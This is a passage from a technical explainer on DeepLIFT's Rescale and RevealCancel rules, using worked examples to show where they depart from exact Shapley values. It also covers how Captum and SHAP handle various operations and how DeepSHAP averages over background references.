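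The minimum network doesn't contradict the claim, read strictly, because it has no bias terms. But scores can also jump when a unit has a bias. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10)$ with the reference (5, 5), the input (8, 2.01) gets scores of 3 and −2.99, while (8, 1.99) gets 0 and 0. The jump depends on whether the reference puts the unit at its bend.

In a network without biases, an all-zero reference gives every ReLU a reference input of zero, the point where its slope changes. DeepLIFT then reduces to gradient × input, so its scores jump when the gradient does. In a trained network with an all-zero reference, first-layer units with small biases come close to jumping in the same way. The jump is entirely approximation error, because the reference stays the same, no sampling is involved, and the exact values hardly change.

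### Two slopes instead of one

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for the minimum example. It sorts the contributions that enter a unit by sign and adds up each group, which gives a positive sum $\Delta z^+$ and a negative sum $\Delta z^-$. It then asks how much each group changes the unit's output $y = f(z)$, once when the group moves first and once when it moves second, and takes the average:

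$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^+) - f(z')\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z' + \Delta z^-)\bigr],$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^-) - f(z')\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(z' + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z' + \Delta z^+)\bigr].$$

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive group and the negative group. Each group gets its own multiplier,

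$$m^+ = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta z^+}, \qquad m^- = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta z^-}.$$

For the minimum at (3, 2) with the reference (0, 0), $z' = 0$, $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -2$. Then

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 2, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 3) = -1.$$

The multipliers are 2/3 and 1/2, whereas Rescale used 1 for both. Feature $i_1$ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and $i_2$ gets 0 + 1 = 1, which are the exact values. More generally, if both inputs are positive and the reference is (0, 0), each input gets half of the minimum.

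RevealCancel also removes the jump, giving (0.995, 0.995) at (1.99, 2) and (1, 1) at (2.01, 2). Contributions within a group all have the same sign, so they can't cancel, and the group's sum approaches zero only if every contribution in it does.

With the reference (0, 4), however, RevealCancel makes no difference. The contributions to the pre-activation are +3 and +2, so both land in the positive group, with $\Delta z^+ = 5$ and $\Delta z^- = 0$. The formula gives $\Delta y^+ = 1$ and a multiplier of 1/5, which is the Rescale slope. The scores are again (2.4, −0.4), with the same error of 0.1. An input's group depends on the sign of its weight and on whether the input is above or below its reference value. Changing the reference can therefore move an input from one group to the other, and so determine whether RevealCancel gives different scores from Rescale.

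A similar jump occurs deeper in a network. RevealCancel stores each hidden unit's difference-from-reference as a positive and a negative part, say +2 and −2, but it assigns both parts to the same group at the next unit, based on the sign of their sum. If that sum moves from just above zero to just below, both parts switch multipliers. With the multipliers 2/3 and 1/2 from above and a connecting weight of 1, the credit passed back through the positive part drops from 1.33 to 1. When the sum is exactly zero, Shrikumar and colleagues give the parts half the weight in each group, so the credit is midway between those two values.

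### When Rescale may be the better choice

RevealCancel takes some extra computation, and it isn't always the better choice. Shrikumar and colleagues would prefer Rescale when a unit responds only above some threshold and anything below that threshold is noise. In that case, they would want a unit that stays inactive to pass back no credit.

If a ReLU has a reference pre-activation of −5 and two inputs contribute +8 and −6, its pre-activation becomes −3, so the unit is off for both the reference and the actual input. The Rescale slope is 0, and neither input gets credit. RevealCancel takes into account that the +8 alone would switch the unit on, with an output of 3, and that the −6 would then switch it off again. It passes back +1.5 to the first input and −1.5 to the second.

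Those are also the exact Shapley values for this unit, so using Rescale to suppress such credit is a deliberate move away from the Shapley value. That may be sensible if the unit detects a pattern that is absent, since a reader probably doesn't want to see partial matches that cancelled out. But if the +8 is a symptom and the −6 is a drug that suppresses it, the reader wants to know about the cancellation. The choice depends on what the units represent, which is rarely obvious. In a simulation with DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues ended up using Rescale in some layers and RevealCancel in others.

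### One group, two groups, more groups

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) relates the two rules by how they group a unit's inputs. Rescale treats all the inputs as one group, whose exact Shapley value is the whole change in the unit's output, while RevealCancel uses two groups. Both rules give each group its exact Shapley value, then approximate the values within the group by dividing its credit proportionally among the inputs.

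Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, formalize this as a *k-partition approximation*, which splits the features into $k$ disjoint sets, computes the exact Shapley value of each set, and distributes it linearly among the set's members. Rescale has $k = 1$, and RevealCancel has $k = 2$, with a threshold of zero separating the sets. (The 2021 definition sorts features by weight times value. The 2019 formulas and Shrikumar and colleagues use weight times difference-from-reference, which is equivalent only if the reference is zero.) More groups can be used, but the computation grows exponentially with $k$. Using one group per input makes the credits for the unit exact but requires the full Shapley value computation.

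One could also keep two groups and move the threshold. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues tried a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, whose name suggests a split at the mean contribution instead of at zero. They tested it on the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$$

with an all-zero reference and 100 inputs, drawing the features from a discrete uniform distribution between −1,000 and 1,000. Four features are few enough for exact Shapley values, so they could measure each rule's mean absolute error directly. The variant was much closer to the exact values than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel, at no additional asymptotic cost.

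A single input shows where the errors come from. The function rises from 100 to 200 at (600, 200, −300, −400), so the credits must add up to 100.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 600 | 200 | −300 | −400 | 125 |
| RevealCancel | 375 | 125 | −171 | −229 | 25 |
| Exact Shapley value | 400 | 150 | −200 | −250 | – |

The pre-activation is 100 on the reference and 200 on the input, so the Rescale slope is 1 and every feature gets its full value as credit. Rescale does not account for the negative features switching the unit off if they are added first. RevealCancel accounts for this between the positive and negative groups, but it still divides each group's credit in proportion to its features' contributions to the pre-activation, which leaves an error of about 25 per feature.

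In about one draw in eight, all four features have the same sign and the original RevealCancel is identical to Rescale. A split at the mean would still produce two groups, which may partly explain why the variant did better. On the minimum network with the reference (0, 4), the contributions +3 and +2 would fall on opposite sides of their mean of 2.5, and the scores would be (2.5, −0.5), which is exactly right.

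The toy test covers one unit and one reference. Its features vary over a range ten times as large as the bias, so strong cancellation is common. A trained network may have much less of it.

### Erasing pixels on MNIST

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on a real task, using a convolutional network that classifies 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They asked which pixels to erase to turn a digit of one class into another, for example an eight into a three or a six. For each of 1,000 images, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target class from its score for the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved toward the target class.

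DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the other backward-pass methods. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse, so treating positive and negative contributions separately seems to matter on real digits too. The units probably receive many opposing contributions in this task, because the score for "eight" depends on some strokes being present and others absent.

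The erasure test is a reasonably fair test of the two rules because erasing a pixel turns it into background, which is also its reference value, so the scores are computed and tested against the same baseline. But the test erases many pixels at once and records only their joint effect, whereas the Shapley value averages each pixel's effect over all orders in which the pixels could be erased. A rule could therefore pick the right pixels to erase and still give them the wrong amounts of credit. The result supports RevealCancel for finding important pixels, but it doesn't show how close the rule's scores are to the exact Shapley values.

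### Small changes to real images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether scores for real images can also change when the image barely does, as in the minimum network. They tested several methods, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, on the pretrained network SqueezeNet, using 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The reference was an image with each colour channel set to its mean value. They explained the predicted class's logit and normalised the absolute scores to add up to one, so that only relative importance counted.

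They then changed each picture too slightly for a viewer to notice, capping the change to any pixel and requiring the predicted class to stay the same. In the mildest version, they moved every pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. They give this figure for DeepLIFT and two other methods together. Random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heat maps, though, so much of the reshuffling was local.

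Deliberate attacks changed the heat maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the most harmful change to a picture in 300 small steps, following the gradient of a measure of how much the heat map changed. That gradient is zero for a ReLU network, so they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and applied the result to the original network. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had been most important, another moved the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third pushed importance into a chosen region. The third attack moved the focus of the DeepLIFT map for a picture of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the picture correctly. They name DeepLIFT among the methods that such attacks change most, and found integrated gradients the hardest to attack. The scores were more robust on CIFAR-10, a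 set of much smaller pictures.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one, so if the two gradients differ, the network is fragile and the methods aren't broken. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, says later researchers also blamed features of the network, such as non-smooth decision boundaries. Similarly, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites work that connects stable attributions to a model's Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast its output can change.

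This defence is convincing for gradients but incomplete for DeepLIFT, which is meant to measure finite differences from a reference, and those can be stable where the gradient is not. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that for methods that remove features, including SHAP, the size of a change to the input limits how much the scores can change. Rescale scores have no such guarantee. For example, moving one input of the minimum function by 0.02 never changes its output by more than 0.02. Yet between (1.99, 2) and (2.01, 2), with the reference (0, 0), the Rescale scores change by about 2, while the exact values change by 0.005 each.

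The ImageNet experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Ghorbani and colleagues used one fixed reference throughout, which rules out sampling and a changed reference. The scores could still have changed because the network's output depended on the pixels differently, because DeepLIFT's approximation introduced error, or both. Computing exact Shapley values for every pixel is infeasible, but one could divide a picture into a dozen patches and compute exact values for the patches before and after adding the noise. If those values stayed the same while the DeepLIFT scores summed over each patch changed, the approximation would be the cause.

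## How errors arise when layers are chained, and how large they are

The scores for a whole network could be wrong even if a rule gave every unit its exact Shapley values, with none of the cancellation errors that affect Rescale in the minimum network. DeepLIFT multiplies credits from one layer to the next, and Shapley values don't combine that way. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) raise this objection to both RevealCancel and DeepSHAP in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*.

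### Exact layers, inexact network

The problem already appears in a product of three features, $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0). The output stays at 0 until the last feature switches from 0 to 1. Each feature comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its exact Shapley value is 1/3.

Suppose a network computes the product in two steps, $h = x_1 x_2$ and then $f = h x_3$, and we compute exact Shapley values for each step. In the final step, $h$ and $x_3$ get 1/2 each. The half assigned to $h$ is then split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The resulting attributions are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which still add up to 1 because each step distributes all the attribution it receives.

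The final step treats $h$ as one player that is either at its reference value or at its actual value. The chained calculation therefore covers only the four orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ switch one right after the other, and leaves out the two in which $x_3$ switches between them. Feature $x_3$ is last in two of those four orders, so it receives 1/2.

If the network multiplied $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ would get the half instead. With ten factors multiplied one at a time, the last one gets 1/2 and the first two get about 0.002 each, although the exact credit is 0.1 each. Depth doesn't always cause errors. Four factors multiplied in pairs, $(x_1 x_2)(x_3 x_4)$, get the exact credit of 1/4 each.

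The reference affects the size of this error too. With the reference (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the output rises by 0.875 and the exact credits are 0.292 each. The chained credits are 0.281, 0.281 and 0.313, so the excess for $x_3$ falls from 50% to about 7%. Chaining misallocates only the part of the output change that comes from interactions between features, and a nearer reference makes that part smaller. The drawback is that the attributions then explain only the change from that nearer reference.

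Things get stranger when one feature feeds several hidden units. Take

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v).$$

For non-negative inputs this equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect. At the input (2, 1) with the reference (0, 0), the exact credits are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The exact Shapley values of the last unit are +2 for $u$ and −1 for $v$. The +2 passes back as 4/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, and the −1 passes back to $x_1$. So $x_1$ gets a third of the credit when it should get none, and $x_2$ gets the other two thirds.

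The last unit's Shapley values include the case where $v$ has risen to 2 while $u$ is still at 0. No mixture of actual and reference features can produce that state, because $x_1$ drives both units. RevealCancel gives these wrong scores. Rescale has a slope of 1 at every unit in this example and gives the correct scores, (0, 1). So a rule that is more accurate for each unit can make the whole network's scores less accurate.

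The same caution applies to systems that mix model types. Chen and colleagues suggest computing exact SHAP values for a tree model, then using Rescale or RevealCancel to pass them down through the model that supplies its inputs. The values are exact for the tree's own inputs, but passing them down is still an approximation.

### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) make the best-known version of the objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. They argue that an attribution method should give the same scores for any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs agree on every input. They call this *implementation invariance*, and DeepLIFT lacks this property. They worry that training could produce different weights for the same function, for reasons as trivial as the random starting point, and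 that the explanations would then differ.

A slightly simplified version of their counterexample uses

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2).$$

The two agree whenever $x_2 \ge 0$. (Sundararajan and colleagues put extra ReLUs around the raw inputs so that their networks agree everywhere. Those ReLUs change nothing for the numbers below.)

At the input (3, 1) both networks output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0. In $A$, the inner ReLU's pre-activation goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3. The outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1. Feature $x_1$ therefore gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and $x_2$ gets −1. In $B$, the single pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and the slope is 1/2, so $x_1$ gets 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −0.5.

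The exact Shapley values average each input's effect over both orders of switching. Switching $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and switching $x_2$ then lowers it to 1. Switching $x_2$ first leaves the output at 0, and switching $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$, which match the scores from $B$ but not those from $A$.

| Reference | Rescale on $A$ | Rescale on $B$ | Exact Shapley values |
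|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Within a row, $A$ and $B$ compute the same function with the same reference, and nothing is sampled, so any difference between their scores is approximation error. The exact values depend only on the function's outputs, so if two equivalent networks get different scores, at least one set is wrong. Two networks can also agree and both be wrong, as with the reference (1, 0), where both are off by 0.5 per feature. With the reference (0, 3), only $A$'s scores are exact, so $B$ is not always the better way to write the function.

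Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a chain rule for finite slopes. But the formula they print describes a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate differences cancel and the rule holds. The rule can fail only with at least two inputs. Their example has two, so their objection is still valid.

Integrated gradients passes the test by construction, because it uses only gradients of the function. On all four references it gives both networks the scores in the column for $B$, and in two of those rows the scores differ from the Shapley values. So implementation invariance and closeness to the Shapley value are separate properties. For the minimum function, where integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree, Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

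People rewrite models for speed or to move them to another library, and a rewrite that leaves every prediction unchanged can still change the DeepLIFT scores.

### Products, gates and attention

In the earlier example of a product, plain gradients gave credits of 4 and 4 although the output rose by only 4. The change in $z = g \cdot h$ explains why:

$$\Delta z = h'\,\Delta g + g'\,\Delta h + \Delta g\,\Delta h.$$

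A program that falls back on plain gradients credits $g$ with $h\,\Delta g$ and $h$ with $g\,\Delta h$. These add up to $\Delta z + \Delta g\,\Delta h$, so the joint term gets counted twice. Averaging over the two orders of switching splits the joint term equally:

$$C_g = \tfrac12 (h + h')\,\Delta g, \qquad C_h = \tfrac12 (g + g')\,\Delta h.$$

With $g = 1$ and $h = 4$:

| Reference $(g', h')$ | Change in $z$ | Plain gradients | Average over both orders |
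|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | −4 and 2 | −3 and 3 |

A gate in a recurrent network multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, and the network computes both the signal and the number from its inputs. Using plain gradients for this multiplication causes no error in the total attribution if either the gate or the signal has the same value for the reference as for the actual input. If both differ, the error grows with the product of the two differences.

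Captum and SHAP's own code both split products symmetrically. Captum extends this split to products of two matrices, giving each matrix a slope equal to the average of the other's actual and reference values. This matters for attention, the operation in transformers that determines how much each token (a word or piece of a word) uses information from the others. Attention multiplies a *query* from one token by a *key* from another, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and multiplies those weights by *values*.

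Chaining causes errors even when the rule for each product is exact. Suppose an attention layer has no softmax, and the first token supplies the query $q$ while the second supplies both the key $k$ and the value $v$. If all three go from 0 to 1, the product $qkv$ changes only if both tokens change, so the exact credit is 1/2 each. The chained rule gives 1/2 to $v$ and 1/4 each to $q$ and $k$, so the second token gets 3/4 and the first gets 1/4.

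Softmax can also cause problems because Captum has one rule for the softmax module (a ready-made layer object) and another for the softmax function, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose the logits for two classes change from (0, 0) to (1, −3), which raises the probability of the first class from 0.5 to 0.98.

- The module's rule divides the change in each probability by the change in the logit at the same position. The first logit gets the whole +0.48.
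- The function's rule begins by subtracting the largest logit, a standard trick to avoid overflow. The logits become (0, −4), so the first one appears not to have moved, and the second gets the whole +0.48.

The exact Shapley values are 0.13 for the first logit and 0.35 for the second. Both rules give the right total. Someone explaining a classifier can avoid the final softmax by explaining the logit, but this doesn't work for the softmaxes inside a transformer.

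### Max-pooling

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. Captum's rule for these layers assigns the whole change in the maximum to one position. This is the position of the maximum on the actual input if the output rises from its reference value, and the position of the maximum on the reference input if the output falls.

For a window with the values (4, 3, 3, 3) and a reference of zeros, the rule gives (4, 0, 0, 0). The exact Shapley values are (1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), because any of the four values can raise the output to 3, but only the largest can raise it from 3 to 4. With a reference of 2 everywhere, the rule gives (2, 0, 0, 0), while the exact values are (1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The error for the largest value drops from 2.25 to 0.75, again because the reference is nearer.

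The routing also makes the scores jump, because a tiny change in either of two almost tied pixels can move all the credit from one to the other. Exact Shapley values avoid these jumps. Ancona and colleagues note, citing Lundberg and Lee, that computing them for a pooling window of $N$ inputs takes only on the order of $N^2$ evaluations, which is few for a window of four. Captum averages over both input orders when a model calls the two-input maximum function, so at (3, 2) with a zero reference the function gives the exact values (2, 1), while a pooling layer gives (3, 0).

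### Operations the software doesn't recognise

DeepLIFT defines a rule for every nonlinear step, but an implementation has rules only for the operations it supports. Captum uses the ordinary gradient at the actual input for all other operations, without warning.

According to Captum's *FAQ*, DeepLIFT doesn't work properly with activations called as functions, and models must use the module versions instead. But the current source code intercepts many of these function calls. The behaviour presumably depends on the installed version, so users can't determine it from the documentation.

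| Operation | Treatment in Captum's current source |
|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU (module or function) | Rescale |
| Product, quotient, minimum or maximum of two varying quantities | average over both orders |
| Product of two varying matrices | each gets the other's average as its slope |
| Max-pooling | whole change to one position |
| Built-in layer normalisation | plain gradient |
| PyTorch's fused attention function | plain gradient |
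| One activation module used twice | error message |

Layer normalisation, which nearly every transformer contains, subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. In the extreme case of just two values, the larger always normalises to 1 and the smaller to −1 (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If the reference is (1, 3) and the input is (3, 1), the first output goes from −1 to 1. Its gradient at the input is zero, so this change of 2 receives no credit.

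Writing the normalisation out by hand can give a different result. Captum's list includes squares, reciprocal square roots and products, so DeepLIFT's rules apply at each of these steps that the hand-written version uses. Batch normalisation is less of a problem because it uses fixed means and variances outside training, which makes it linear. This is one reason to switch a model out of training mode before explaining it, as the SHAP library's documentation also advises.

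Reusing an activation module in Captum at least causes a visible error. Captum stores each activation's inputs and outputs on the module, so a second use overwrites the values from the first. The backward pass deletes the stored values after using them once, so they are missing when it reaches the module again, and it stops with an error. Creating a separate ReLU object for each place the network uses one avoids this.

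Recurrent networks pose another problem because Captum can't access the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in versions. Captum's developers recommend building a custom version from parts it can access. Captum users also can't avoid Rescale's cancellation errors by switching to RevealCancel, which Captum's *attribution algorithms* page lists only as planned for a later release.

### What a correct total can detect

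Both libraries can compare the sum of the scores with the change in output. SHAP does this by default in its additivity check. Captum returns the difference on request as a *convergence delta*.

The check detects missing rules. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from a software package for DNA models, gives an example using a convolutional model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to a DNA sequence. One of the model's outputs is a profile with one value per position. To get a single number to explain, the tutorial multiplies each logit in the profile by its softmax probability and adds up the results. The software had no rule for that multiplication, and the totals were off by 0.66 to 1.40 over 20 references.

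After the tutorial registered the multiplication as a nonlinear operation, the discrepancies fell to about one ten-millionth, but this doesn't show that the scores are right. Like Captum's rule for the softmax module, the registered rule divides each output's change by the change in the logit at the same position, even though each probability depends on all the logits. A rule of that form gives a correct total whether or not the individual shares make sense.

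For DeepLIFT, the convergence delta is zero by construction whenever every step has a rule. The DeepLIFT section of Captum's README, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, therefore goes too far in saying that the delta can "serve as a proxy of how accurate the algorithm's approximation is." That description is reasonable for integrated gradients, where the delta reflects the error from replacing an integral with a finite number of steps.

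The README's example is a counterexample to the claim. It applies DeepLIFT to a toy network with three inputs, three ReLUs and a zero reference, and prints the scores for two random inputs along with deltas of exactly zero. The network is small enough to work out the Shapley values by hand.

| Input | DeepLIFT scores in the README | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.52, 0.25) | (−0.59, −1.55, −1.01) | (−0.34, −1.55, −1.26) |
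| (0.69, 0.07, 0.87) | (0.00, −0.22, −5.20) | (−0.69, −0.22, −4.51) |

For the input (0.69, 0.07, 0.87), DeepLIFT gives the first feature a score of zero. Its exact credit is −0.69, three times that of the second feature. The error comes from one hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1)$, through the same cancellation as in the minimum network. The README also lists integrated gradients scores, which match DeepLIFT's because the two methods always agree for a ReLU network with a zero reference and no biases before its ReLUs. So neither the delta nor the agreement between the two methods reveals the error.

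The check can also raise a false alarm. The tangermeme tutorial applies the usual correction for DNA letters to the slopes. Captum computes its deltas after any such custom step, and they were between −2.3 and −3.8 even though Captum's scores matched tangermeme's. Without the correction, the deltas were again near zero.

With several references, Captum returns a delta for every pair of input and reference, and the README suggests averaging the deltas for each input. Positive and negative deltas can cancel in that average, so the largest absolute value is safer to check. SHAP's documentation describes its total as the output minus the average output over the background set, and a comparison with that average could hide opposite errors in the same way.

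### Errors measured against exact values

The clearest experiments on how large these errors are in trained networks come from Ancona and colleagues. They compared Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients and several other methods with Shapley values on three tasks, always with a zero reference. They measured both the typical size of the error and how well each method ranked the features.

Exact Shapley values were computed for only one task, predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features: age, sex and 16 voice measurements. This took $2^{18}$ = 262,144 runs of the network for each of 100 patient records. The other two tasks have too many features for exact computation, so their Shapley values were estimated by sampling random orders of the features until the estimates settled. For 50 DNA sequences of 200 letters each, this took about 800,000 iterations per sequence. For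 50 MNIST digits and a convolutional network with max-pooling, it took about 6 million runs and four hours.

Ancona and colleagues wanted to test their own method, *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation* (DASP), which avoids passing credit backward. DASP computes the mean and variance of each first-layer pre-activation when a random set of $k$ features is switched on. It then carries these means and variances forward through the network, treating each unit's value as normally distributed. A feature's score is the difference it makes to the mean output, averaged over different values of $k$. For $N$ features and $K$ set sizes, this takes on the order of $N \times K$ runs, far more than DeepLIFT needs. DASP also has an approximation error, because the values are only roughly normal and the method ignores correlations between units.

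On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than any version of DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues conclude that methods based on backpropagation are "fast but coarse Shapley values approximators". On the DNA task, the best of these methods was the mixture that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended for it, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. The choice of rule therefore matters in trained networks as well as toy ones. It is encouraging that the recommended mixture also did well under a different measure of quality.

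These experiments don't show how the error depends on the reference, because the reference was always zero. The toy examples suggest that the error could depend on it a lot. The comparison also leaves out DeepSHAP, which is the same as Rescale when the only reference is zero, so the experiments don't measure the error of an average over many references. Errors with opposite signs might partly cancel in such an average, but nothing guarantees it.

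Exact Shapley values may themselves be a flawed standard for measuring these errors. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that some of the mixtures of input and reference used to compute them are so unlike the training data that they distort the credits. If a network behaves erratically on half-erased images, that behaviour affects the exact Shapley values but mostly doesn't affect DeepLIFT's scores, which use no mixtures. Someone who distrusts the mixtures may not mind this difference, but then can't argue that the scores are trustworthy because they approximate Shapley values.

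Anyone whose model has about 20 features or fewer can compute exact Shapley values for a few dozen predictions instead of relying on typical error figures. For models with more features, estimates from randomly sampled feature orders converge to the exact values as more orders are sampled. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that methods usable on any model give estimates that vary randomly, while methods built for one type of model, such as DeepSHAP, are much faster. Comparing the fast scores with slow estimates for a few predictions is a good way to gauge their error for a particular network and reference.

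### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

Coarse scores can still reflect what the network does. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the heat maps from many methods that modify backpropagation hardly depend on the parameters of a network's later layers, but DeepLIFT was an exception.

Several of the failing methods fail because they pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the credits by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to push every starting point toward the same pattern. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) three times turns (1, 0), the starting point for one class, into (14, 13), and (0, 1), the starting point for the other, into (13, 14). After scaling, the two heat maps are nearly the same, although they are supposed to explain different classes.

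DeepLIFT's multipliers keep the signs of the weights. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the same three steps give (14, −13) and (−13, 14), so a feature that counts for one class counts against the other. Passing this test doesn't show that a method's scores are right, since the wrong scores for network $A$ also depend on its last layer. But a method that fails it can't explain why a network predicted one class over another, with any reference.

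## How DeepSHAP averages over a background set

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP used a single reference, the average input. In 2019, Chen and colleagues instead averaged DeepLIFT scores over a background set of many references, and described the change as fixing a problem in the first formulation.

### From the average input to the average score

In symbols, Lundberg and Lee's two assumptions lead from the expected output to the average input as follows:

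$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \\
&\approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr] && \text{(if the features are independent)} \\
&\approx f\bigl(x_S;\, \mathbb{E}[X_{N \setminus S}]\bigr) && \text{(if the model is linear)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line draws the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the values of the known ones. Chen and colleagues stop at this line because the next one assumes a linear model, and a deep network isn't linear.

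With a background set $D$, that line becomes a plain average over references:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. If we write $w(S)$ for its weights, insert the average and exchange the two sums, we get

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} \Bigl\{ \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}};\, x'_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}) - f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

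The expression in braces is the single-reference Shapley value for $x'$, so the interventional Shapley value is exactly the average of the single-reference values for any model. DeepSHAP replaces each single-reference value with a DeepLIFT score, and this is the only inexact step.

According to the 2019 theorem, the average "approaches the true SHAP values for a given distribution", a slightly stronger claim than the proof supports. The proof starts with the conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's first line, then replaces it one step later with the marginal expectation in their second line. The two are equal if the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

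Shrikumar and colleagues had already recommended averaging over several references as a heuristic before 2019, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2021 paper, and the theorem gave a reason for doing so.

For a linear model the change makes no difference. If $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, feature $i$ gets $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ against the reference $x'$. The average of these scores is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$, which is also the score against the average reference. Lundberg and Lee give this formula under the name Linear SHAP. (They print $b$ as the starting value to which the scores are added. It should be the average output, $b + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$, or the total misses the prediction.)

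The two versions can give very different results for the minimum network. The input is again (3, 2), and the background set contains (0, 4) and (4, 0).

| Reference | Output at reference | Rescale scores | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 0 | (2.4, −0.4) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| (4, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Average over both | 0 | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Mean input, (2, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

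Using the mean input as the reference gives both features an attribution of zero. Those zeros are exact for that reference, but the mean is a poor comparison because it is unlike either of the references it averages. Each reference has one large value and one small one, and the network outputs 0 on both. Their mean has two middling values, and the network outputs 2 on it, the same as on the input being explained, so there is no difference to attribute. Real data has the same problem whenever the average is something that never occurs, such as a patient who is 45% female.

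(The 2017 formulas measure each hidden unit against its own average value. In this example the ReLU averages 2 over the background set but outputs 0 on the mean input, so the formulas are open to two readings. Chen and colleagues take the method to be DeepLIFT with the average input as its reference.)

### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary reference. A feature whose value matches one reference gets no credit from that comparison but can still get credit from the others. Chen and colleagues found this benefit in photographs of dark objects, where a black reference had given the dark pixels little credit.

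The average includes the approximation error from each comparison. In the table, each feature's error is 0.1 against the reference (0, 4) and zero against (4, 0), so its average error is 0.05.

Errors can also cancel, as they do for the earlier population with half its members at (0, 0) and half at (5, 5):

| Reference | Rescale scores | Exact Shapley values |
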